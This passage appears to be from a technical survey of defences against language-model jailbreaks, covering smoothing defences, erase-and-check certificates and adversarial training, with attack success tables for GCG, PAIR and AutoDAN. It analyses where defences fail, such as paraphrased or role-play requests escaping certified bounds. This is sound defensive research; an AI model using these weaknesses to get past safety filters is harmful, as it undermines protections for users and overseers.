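Against GCG, the defence worked about as well as the theory suggests. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 fell below 1%. The headline figures come from the best setting in a sweep over five values of $q$ and six of $N$, so a developer choosing a setting in advance may get slightly worse results. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) reran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with ten copies and 10% swaps, and the success rate of 100 stored GCG prompts fell from 94% to 7%.

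Adding more noise did not always lower the measured jailbreak rate. At $q = 20\%$, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the keyword rule that Robey and colleagues used for GCG counted such replies as jailbreaks.

For PAIR, whose prompts are natural language, Robey and colleagues used ten copies and 5% of characters. They compared SmoothLLM with a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity is higher than that of every plain request in the test set:

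| Model | PAIR success, no defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, which is a real gain against a fluent attack. The largest drop, on GPT-3.5, is weaker evidence because the perplexity filter did almost as well there, so most of the successful prompts must have been less natural than any plain request. The paper's main text gives a 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5, but this comparison shows about a sixfold one. Hase and colleagues found a smaller effect on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of 82 stored PAIR prompts from 84.1% to 65.8%.

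These averages probably combine two groups of prompts. The vote pushes each prompt towards certain success or failure, depending on which side of one half its $\alpha$ lies. If PAIR succeeds half as often overall, typos probably break about half of its prompts reliably and leave the rest working. An attacker who can try several prompts only has to find one that still works.

Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG needs the gradient of the model's output with respect to the prompt, but SmoothLLM has no such gradient because it samples random copies and takes a vote. They therefore built a differentiable stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, ran GCG against it and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

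That is useful evidence about suffixes, but the stand-in is only an approximation. Image researchers had already found defences that looked strong because their gradients were uninformative. PAIR doesn't need gradients, since it works from the model's replies. In the abstract of the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) make the more modest claim that SmoothLLM "offers improved robustness", whereas the earlier version described it as setting the state of the art.

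### Replacing the strict assumption with a measured one

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested $k$-instability directly. They generated GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 harmful requests, changed increasing numbers of characters and measured how often the attacks still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off, following the curve

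$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx a\,e^{-bk} + c.$$

They explain the shape by supposing that an attack relies on a few critical characters. If each change has probability $p$ of hitting one, the attack survives $k$ changes with probability $(1-p)^k$, which decays exponentially. The constant $c$ is the success rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$.

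Their replacement assumption has two parameters. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if, given that at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The vote formula stays the same, and $\alpha$ gets a lower bound:

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{k+},$$

where $P_{k+}$ is the probability that at least $k$ alterations fall in the suffix. In their worked case, an organisation accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve then gives $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 alterations, $P_{k+}$ is about 0.98, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. A vote over ten copies then succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, if the assumption holds for the prompt in question.

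That last condition is a problem because the definition concerns a single suffix, while the fitted curve averages over hundreds of prompts. When the average is 5%, the curve can't show whether every attack survives 5% of alterations or 5% of attacks survive almost every alteration. Voting would stop nearly all attacks in the first case, but it would not stop that 5% of attacks in the second.

For PAIR, the success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher than for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to PAIR's reliance on meaning, which a few changed characters rarely disturb. A defender can require more changes or accept a larger $\varepsilon$, but if the curve levels off above the chosen $\varepsilon$, no value of $k$ satisfies the definition. One of their fits has $c = 0.043$, so no number of changed characters could bring $\varepsilon$ down to 4%.

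The revised guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt, and it must be refitted for each combination of model, attack and type of alteration. Because it is based on known attacks, it is closer to a forecast than to a proof of security against unknown ones.

### Rewording the prompt

Typos are a poor way to disturb a prompt's meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which keeps the copying and voting but has the model reword each copy. It uses seven operations: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting as a structured document.

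A small network chooses which operations to apply to each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG prompts, PAIR prompts and ordinary instructions, rewarding refusals of the attacks and correct answers to the instructions. It learned to summarise or reformat suspicious prompts and to make only light edits to ordinary ones. Summarising can help against a fluent jailbreak because the summary may leave out the fictional setting but keep the harmful request.

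They tested it against an adaptive PAIR, which rewrote its prompts in response to the defended model's replies:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 16% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 48% | 4% | 36% |
| Summarising only | 38% | 0% | 26% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 34% | 2% | 20% |

This is much better evidence than results on stored prompts, because the attacker could adapt to the defence. On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth let through 20% of PAIR prompts prepared against the undefended model, but 34% under the adaptive attack.

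The network's training data included PAIR prompts but not prompts from AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to refine handwritten jailbreaks. The network still cut AutoDAN's success rate from 90% to 42% on Vicuna and from 36% to 18% on Llama 2, again with the attack aimed at the defended model.

Most of the benefit seems to come from summarising. The test had 50 requests, so the difference between 38% and 34% on Vicuna is two requests. Operations that preserve the whole prompt helped much less. Adaptive PAIR still succeeded 72% of the time after translation, 68% after spelling correction and 64% after paraphrasing. Rewording therefore helps mainly when it discards part of what the attacker wrote. A jailbreak whose framing survives a summary would keep more of its effect.

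SemanticSmooth has no supporting theorem, and Ji and colleagues do not claim one. In the published version, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) also test it against manually written jailbreaks and again report strong robustness.

### Masking words, and noise in the embeddings

Self-denoised smoothing hides random words and asks the model to fill the gaps before answering. The method comes from text classification, where it does have a certificate. Suppose an attacker replaces a few words in a film review to change the sentiment label. Any masked copy that hides all the replaced words is identical to a masked copy of the original review. If such copies are common enough and the vote is clear enough, the replacements cannot change the winning label.

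The certificate is useful only if the model classifies masked text well. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) proposes filling in the masked words because developers do not train language models to handle missing words.

Defending against more word replacements requires masking much of the text. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) got the best results against attacks that replace 5% of the words when they masked 70% of the words in film reviews and 80% in news items. At those levels, they deleted the masked words instead of filling them in. A reader can often guess whether a review is positive from a quarter of its words, but a chat model could not follow most instructions with so many words missing.

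The certificate therefore does not apply to jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues do not claim that it does. It assumes an original text with a correct label and a limited number of replaced words, but someone who writes a jailbreak from scratch has no such limit.

The experiments on jailbreaks used ten copies with 5% to 30% of words masked. Ji and colleagues measured the share of 50 harmful requests that the model recognised and refused, and they counted replies such as "I'm having difficulty understanding your question" as failures. Against an adaptive PAIR with up to 20 attempts per request, undefended Vicuna refused 28%. With self-denoised smoothing it refused 58% to 68%, depending on the share of masked words, compared with 42% to 56% for SmoothLLM.

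So this defence also helped against a fluent attack that could adapt. It is less clear how much filling in the masked words contributed. With 30% of the words masked, filling them in raised refusals only from 66% to 68%, a difference of one request. With 5% masked, it raised refusals from 40% to 64%.

Hase and colleagues used a method closer to the one for images, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the user's text, where small changes are possible. Their model processes ten noisy versions in parallel, chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by vote, then continues normally. The idea is that a reply that opens with a refusal usually remains a refusal. On the stored PAIR prompts, attack success on Vicuna fell to 50% with mild noise and 30.4% with strong noise, but the strong noise also worsened ordinary answers. They prove no guarantee, and an attack designed against this defence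 might succeed more often than the stored prompts did.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method first damages each copy with random changes to characters or words. It then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations, so that the model receives readable text. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets one of those refusals. Otherwise, the model answers the original question.

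They also prove a result for any defence of this kind, whatever the alteration. To succeed with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $N$ independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. For 95% success, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.89 with ten copies, 0.62 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000. The required value falls towards one half but never below it, which agrees with the vote calculation above.

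The bound is quite loose for small $N$, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. Under the exact formula, ten copies already reach 95% at $\alpha = 0.70$.

The theorem leaves open whether a given jailbreak meets the condition. To connect $\alpha$ to the amount of disruption $q$, Lin and colleagues assume that

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$$

for some positive constant $L$. In words, refusals become more likely at a steady minimum rate as the prompt gets more damaged. They describe $L$ as a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally limits how fast a function can change and does not force it to rise. The inequality is an additional assumption about the attack. It is plausible for a GCG suffix and much less certain for a role-play prompt, where the repair step may restore the framing along with the grammar.

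Lin and colleagues discuss that risk. They argue that the damage is local while the rewriting covers the whole prompt, so the two should not cancel out, and their experiments support them, at least for PAIR. These are the success rates of a PAIR attacker working directly against each model, with or without a defence:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth, learned choice | Disrupt-and-rectify, learned choice |
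|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 40% | 22% | 16% |

The new method beat both older smoothing defences on all four models, and on Vicuna it stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But it improved on SemanticSmooth by only two to six points, so most of the gain again comes from rewording.

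AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that automatically finds and combines jailbreak strategies, was harder to stop. Lin and colleagues prepared its prompts against undefended models, which made the test easier for the defence. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 1% on Llama 2 and from 64% to 31% on GPT-3.5. The rate fell to 38% on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5, from 80% and 60% respectively.

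## Erase-and-check and other proofs about bounded edits

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile an attack is, which a defender cannot know in advance. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence with a proof that makes no assumption about fragility. Their method, erase-and-check, filters prompts before they reach the chat model, without changing the model itself.

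### Deleting the suffix

The defender needs a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels a text harmful or harmless, and chooses a maximum number of tokens to delete, $d$. Erase-and-check then works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest, then delete the last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

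Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of erase-and-check's deletions removes exactly the suffix and leaves $P$. If the filter flags $P$ on its own, erase-and-check must reject $P+\alpha$. This proof holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it.

The theorem states the same thing for a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests. Let $F(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags $P$ and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the same for erase-and-check. Then

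$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[C(P+\alpha)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[F(P)\right] \qquad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha|\le d.$$

The right-hand side is the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so the certificate can be computed without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, flagged 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 held-out test requests. The certified rates are therefore 92% and 100%.

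The deletions improve detection. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, 12-token suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero.

The guarantee also depends on a single flag being enough to reject the prompt. If the defender instead took a majority vote over the same texts, the guarantee would cover only suffixes of up to $d/2$ tokens, and often fewer. This is because any text with fewer than $|\alpha|$ deletions still contains part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter passes all such texts.

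The same argument works for attacks that add text elsewhere, if the defender tries more deletions:

- **Suffix:** the attacker adds tokens at the end, and the defender deletes from the end.
- **Insertion:** the attacker adds one block anywhere, and the defender deletes every possible block of up to $d$ tokens.
- **Infusion:** the attacker scatters tokens through the request, and the defender deletes every possible set of up to $d$ tokens.

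The number of texts to check rises so steeply with the number of deleted tokens that Kumar and colleagues, using Llama 2 as the filter, stopped at 12 deleted tokens for insertion attacks and three for infusion attacks.

### The filter's mistakes

The theorem gives no protection for the 8% of requests that the Llama 2 filter misses. The certified rate is an average over a fixed list of requests, but an attacker can look for a request that the filter misses, or reword their own to try to get it through. If either works, they don't need a suffix.

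The 100% figure comes from a test with no misses in 120 requests, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% at 95% confidence. The test requests came from AdvBench, the same list as the 400 that Kumar and colleagues used to train and tune the filter. AdvBench requests are direct commands averaging 16 tokens, so the figure does not measure how often the filter recognises the same requests inside a story or a persona. The theorem puts no lower limit on that rate either.

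The theorem covers some fluent attacks. Since $\alpha$ can be any text, it could be a polite sentence giving a respectable reason for the request. The guarantee applies if that sentence has at most $d$ tokens and follows the unaltered request. It does not apply if the added text is longer than $d$ tokens or the attacker rewrites the request to fit a plot, because no permitted deletion would recover the original request.

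Erase-and-check has no guarantee for harmless prompts, and each deletion adds another check that could wrongly flag one. With up to 20 deletions from the end, it still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

The rule also ignores additions that change a request's meaning. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suffix that tells the model not to answer the question. A sensible filter would change the prompt's label from harmful to safe, but erase-and-check cannot.

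### What replaces Gaussian noise

Erase-and-check tries every deletion on its list, while randomised smoothing samples random changes and estimates a probability. Gaussian noise does not work for text because token IDs are arbitrary labels, and adjacent IDs stand for unrelated words.

A defender can add the noise to the embeddings instead, as Hase and colleagues did. A proof can then cover small changes to the embeddings, but replacing even one token usually changes its embedding a lot. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that such certificates typically fail to cover edits of any size. Gaussian smoothing also compares inputs with the same number of values, whereas texts vary in length.

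Researchers therefore randomise text by masking, deleting or randomly replacing some of its tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with synonyms, which keeps the copies readable. In each case, the proof relies on overlap, as it did for masked film reviews. The more often the original text and the attacker's version produce the same copy, the less the vote can shift.

Random deletion has an advantage when the attacker can change the length of the text, because a text and a copy with three added words can both shrink to the same sequence after enough deletions. Huang and colleagues use this to certify against insertions, deletions and substitutions, although their noise consists only of deletions. *AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, because these can lose more words and still be classifiable.

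They tested it on sentiment in reviews, spam detection and spotting unreliable news. The average certified number of edits rose by more than 50% over earlier methods, and the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million.

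Like the certificate for masked text, this one assumes an original text with a correct label. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### Bounding the worst case with a knapsack

Chen and colleagues used attacks to set an upper limit on how robust a defence could be, and proofs to set a lower limit. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and could add a 20-token suffix to each of 50 AdvBench requests. They tested a perplexity filter and three defences that add protective text to the prompt, using Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack succeeded every time, except on Llama 2, where one defence blocked it for 2% of requests.

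These are worst-case results. Chen and colleagues stress that the same defences are practical against attackers who know less. In their tests where the attacker had no access to the defence, several defences stopped nearly every attack on the Llama models.

The full-access attack failed on 62% to 88% of requests when the defence used randomness, as SmoothLLM does. Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that these defences are strong, because randomness disrupts the attack's search for a suffix even when a successful one exists. They therefore derived a lower bound that holds for every attack in a stated perturbation set.

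Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's version and $z$ a noisy copy. The detector flags noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p_A$. As in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the worst case is the detector that has this same $p_A$ but flags the fewest noisy copies of $x_{\text{adv}}$. Chen and colleagues find it by solving a knapsack problem, the puzzle of filling a bag of fixed capacity with the best choice of items:

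- Each possible noisy copy $z$ is an item.
- Its weight is $p(z \mid x)$, the probability that noise turns the original prompt into $z$.
- Its value is $p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}})$, the probability that noise turns the attacker's version into $z$.
- The chosen items are the copies that the worst-case detector flags. Their weights must add up to $p_A$, and their total value should be as small as possible.

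The solution is to take the items in increasing order of value divided by weight until their total weight reaches $p_A$. Their total value is the smallest probability with which any such detector could flag the attacker's version. This method gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise, and it also works for any random token changes whose probabilities can be calculated.

Masking is the easiest case. Suppose the defender masks each token with probability $\beta$ and the attacker has changed $r$ tokens. A noisy copy hides all the changes with probability $\beta^r$, and such copies look the same whichever prompt they came from. In the worst case, the detector misses the attack in every other copy, so

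$$p_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; p_A - (1-\beta^r),$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the probability of flagging a noisy copy of the attacker's version.

The table gives the average certified sizes on AdvBench. Chen and colleagues changed 10% of tokens to certify against edits anywhere in the request, and 25% of the tokens after the request to certify against suffixes.

| Random change | Edits anywhere, Llama 3 | Edits anywhere, GPT-4o | Suffix length, Llama 3 |
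|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.82 tokens | 2.00 tokens | 6.57 tokens |
| Random replacement | 1.54 tokens | 2.02 tokens | 6.41 tokens |

(The paper's abstract credits the 6.41 to GPT-4o, but the results are for Llama 3.)

Better models or mathematics could not raise the figures for edits anywhere in a prompt by much, because changing one word can turn a request for a bomb recipe into a request for a cake recipe, and a good detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimate that this limits the average for AdvBench to 2.12 tokens, so GPT-4o is already close to the maximum, though the gap is wider for longer requests.

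The certificates apply to a detector that labels the prompt, not to the chat model's reply. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the reply too, but say the resulting bound may be too weak to be practical.

Even for the detector, the guarantee is weaker than the certified sizes suggest. With 10% masking and two changed tokens, $\beta^r$ is 0.01, so the share of noisy copies that the detector is guaranteed to flag is at most 1%. For a six-token suffix with 25% masking, the guaranteed share is at most about one in 4,000. Random replacement gives almost the same numbers when the vocabulary is large.

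Such a guarantee helps only if the defender rejects a prompt when even a tiny share of its copies is suspicious. That requires a detector that almost never raises a false alarm, and Chen and colleagues wrote their detector's instructions with this aim. It also requires many copies: if the detector flags only 1% of them, the defender needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. Real detectors should do much better than this worst case, but the evidence for that comes from tests, not from the proof.

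In one of those tests, the defence made Vicuna less robust. The defence uses another model to repair each noisy copy before passing it on. Against an attack that places example exchanges before the request, Vicuna was robust for 66% of requests when undefended, but only 16% with random replacement and repair. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repair may have reworded the requests so that their harmful intent was harder to see.

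### Certificates published in 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certified sizes. Their method makes copies of the prompt and hides a random part of the user's tokens in each, keeping the developer's instructions and the chat formatting intact. The model decides whether to refuse each copy, and the method uses the majority decision. They first fine-tune the model on prompts with random tokens hidden, so that it learns to judge a request from the remaining tokens, and call this step noise-augmented alignment tuning.

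GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when each copy kept 70% of the user's tokens. The reported average certificate on the GCG prompts was 14.6 changed tokens, almost the length of an average AdvBench request.

That certificate does not follow from their proof. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the winning and losing labels. The theorem as printed requires

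$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho,$$

but the last line of the proof gives

$$p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho.$$

An example shows that the second condition is the right one. If every copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A proof that assumes nothing about the model has to allow for errors on all of those copies, which would be enough for the attacker to win the vote. So at this setting, the proof cannot certify robustness to even one changed token.

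The corrected condition gives very different sizes from the reported ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how well the model still works on ordinary questions:

| Share of the user's tokens kept | Reported median certificate | Largest certificate the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
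| 50% | 15 tokens | none | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | none | 67.9% |

A six-token certificate would still be larger than Chen and colleagues' two-token certificate, but it would require hiding 90% of every prompt, and the model would then answer only about a third of the MMLU questions correctly. The measured fall in attack success does not depend on the theorem, so the tuning may still be a useful defence against attacks like those tested.

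*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML in 2026, addresses a different weakness. A certificate that only counts changed tokens treats a near-synonym and an unrelated word as equally large changes. The paper's method selects random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, so its certificate depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. To handle suffixes, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that a suffix replaces padding instead of lengthening the prompt.

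This measures a change of wording more sensibly, since replacing "big" with "large" should count as a small change. But it still compares the texts position by position. Reordering a sentence can put unrelated words in the same positions, which makes the measured change large even though the meaning is the same.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends the proofs to filters that judge a picture and a text together. The certificate covers an attacker who changes a limited number of tokens and alters the picture by a limited Euclidean distance. The main test uses hateful memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together.

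They show that separate certificates for the text and the picture cannot simply be combined, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. Like Chen and colleagues, they certify only that the filter's score stays above a threshold well under one half. They acknowledge that a lower threshold gives larger certificates but weaker confidence.

### How many tokens a paraphrase changes

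Kumar and colleagues' harmless test prompts include "Describe the folklore and traditions associated with Halloween." Someone could ask for the same thing with "What myths and customs belong to 31 October?" If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, both sentences have eight tokens and differ in all eight positions. Even with insertions and deletions allowed, changing one into the other takes at least eight edits.

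If these were harmful requests, the paraphrase would be about four times as far from the original as the two-token limit that Chen and colleagues certify for GPT-4o. A lighter rewording, such as replacing "traditions" with "customs" and "associated" with "linked", might fall within that limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a certificate for two changes to an eight-token request covers about 70 billion texts, nearly all of which are nonsense.

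The suffix certificates do not apply, whether they cover six tokens or 20, because the paraphrase does not contain the original sentence. Erase-and-check fails for the same reason in all three modes. Deleting tokens from "What myths and customs belong to 31 October?" cannot produce the word "Describe". Erase-and-check rejects the prompt only if its filter flags the new wording or some fragment of it.

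A larger certificate would not solve the problem either. To include this paraphrase, it would have to cover eight changed tokens, and eight changes can turn the Halloween request into any other eight-word sentence, such as "Explain how solar panels turn sunlight into electricity." A filter with such a certificate would have to give both requests the same label.

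## Training language models on attacks found by search

Certificates for text apply only within a fixed number of edits, so they cover little beyond the original wording. Adversarial training does not have this limit, because a model may learn to refuse attacks that are many edits away from any training example. The main difficulty is producing enough attacks to train on.

### Why the method for images did not carry over

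Mądry and colleagues took seven steps to search for a new worst-case alteration of each picture. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard GCG run takes 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step. That is 256,000 model evaluations for one 20-token suffix.

The search is slow because tokens are discrete. A gradient shows how to shift an embedding to make a harmful reply more likely, but the shifted embedding usually doesn't match any token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on the candidates to find the best one.

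Jain and colleagues made an early attempt at adversarial training in 2023, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They considered it infeasible to run GCG during training, so they used attack prompts that people had written while testing an earlier chat model. They trained LLaMA, an open model, to follow instructions, and for 20% of the training examples they used one of these prompts with a refusal as the correct reply. They also gave further training of this kind to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that already followed instructions. The resulting models complied with harmful requests about as often as before:

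| Training | Plain harmful requests | With a GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA, instructions and attack prompts | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, further training with attack prompts | 89% | 95% |

This was a weak test of adversarial training, because the models hardly refused anything initially and were never trained on GCG suffixes. A harsher version also trained the model to make the harmful replies in the collection less probable. That model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When Jain and colleagues used fewer attack prompts, the model repeated a single token in response to almost everything.

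Another obstacle is choosing the correct reply. An altered picture keeps its original label, but it is unclear what would count as an attack on a harmless request, which should get a helpful answer with or without a suffix. If developers train the model only on harmful requests, it soon refuses everything, so they have to combine attacks on those requests with ordinary conversations.

Jain and colleagues also questioned limiting the size of attacks, since nobody checks whether a prompt looks normal. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. This makes sense for GCG, but a person can write a role-play prompt without any computing.

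### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

Generating one GCG prompt from scratch takes 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, even for a fairly small model with seven billion parameters. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a way to run GCG during training that saves computation by improving old attacks instead of starting new ones each time. The paper's main contribution is a standard test for attacks and defences, with 510 harmful tasks and its own judge model.

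R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model using the improved prompts and some ordinary conversations.

Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Its 500 training steps include 20,000 GCG steps, as many as 40 standard GCG runs. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

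Let $x$ be an attack prompt, $t$ the harmful reply that GCG is trying to make likely and $r$ a fixed refusal. Let $x'$ and $y'$ be an ordinary request and a good answer to it. Training minimises

$$\underbrace{-\log\left(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\right)}_{\text{away from harm}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(r\mid x)}_{\text{towards refusal}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')}_{\text{normal behaviour}},$$

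averaged over the examples. The away term is large when the model is likely to comply, and the towards term is large when it is unlikely to refuse. The last term preserves normal behaviour. Without it, the model could minimise the other two by refusing every request.

Mazeika and colleagues point out that R2D2 has a different purpose from adversarial training for images, which keeps a classifier's output stable. R2D2 is meant to make certain outputs unlikely for any input, although it can train only on the inputs that GCG finds.

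GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 at the same size. R2D2 also resisted every attack in the comparison better than Zephyr, an ordinary chat model with the same base. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a standard chat model with the same base scored 6.5.

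### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search over tokens. Their attack changes the embeddings directly, adding a small vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. The length of each vector must stay below a limit $\epsilon$, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The search takes ten steps of the form

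$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^k),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a harmful reply. This is almost the same as the search for images. The main difference is that the image search moves away from the correct label, while this one moves towards a particular wrong answer. The altered embeddings generally match no real text, so no user could type the attacks that the model trains on.

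Their first method, CAT, uses a loss with the same three parts as R2D2's:

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from harm}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{towards refusal}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')}_{\text{normal behaviour}},$$

where $y$ is a refusal. The away term has a different form from R2D2's, which matters once the harmful reply is already improbable. At a probability of 0.01, R2D2's away term is about 0.01, close to its minimum of zero, so the model gains little by lowering the probability further. CAT's term keeps falling as the probability shrinks, and Xhonneux and colleagues added a cutoff so that training does not push too far. When they tried R2D2's version in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

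Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, whose probabilities are $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful reply towards the refusal. CAPO minimises $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, so the target is a fixed shift rather than the largest possible one. This discourages the model from learning to refuse everything. A smaller $\beta$ sets a larger target, which made models more robust but less useful in the CAPO experiments.

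CAPO and CAT need far less computation than R2D2. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAPO reduces computation 299-fold over a whole training run, but this figure is based on 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. At 3.2 seconds per update on one GPU, CAPO's 360 updates take about 19 minutes and CAT's 780 take about 42 minutes. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours, roughly 400 times as long as CAPO and 180 times as long as CAT. Some of this saving comes from standard shortcuts, such as training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

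The original tests used 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 percentage points. These are the attack success rates on three of the five models:

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | PAIR, before | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |

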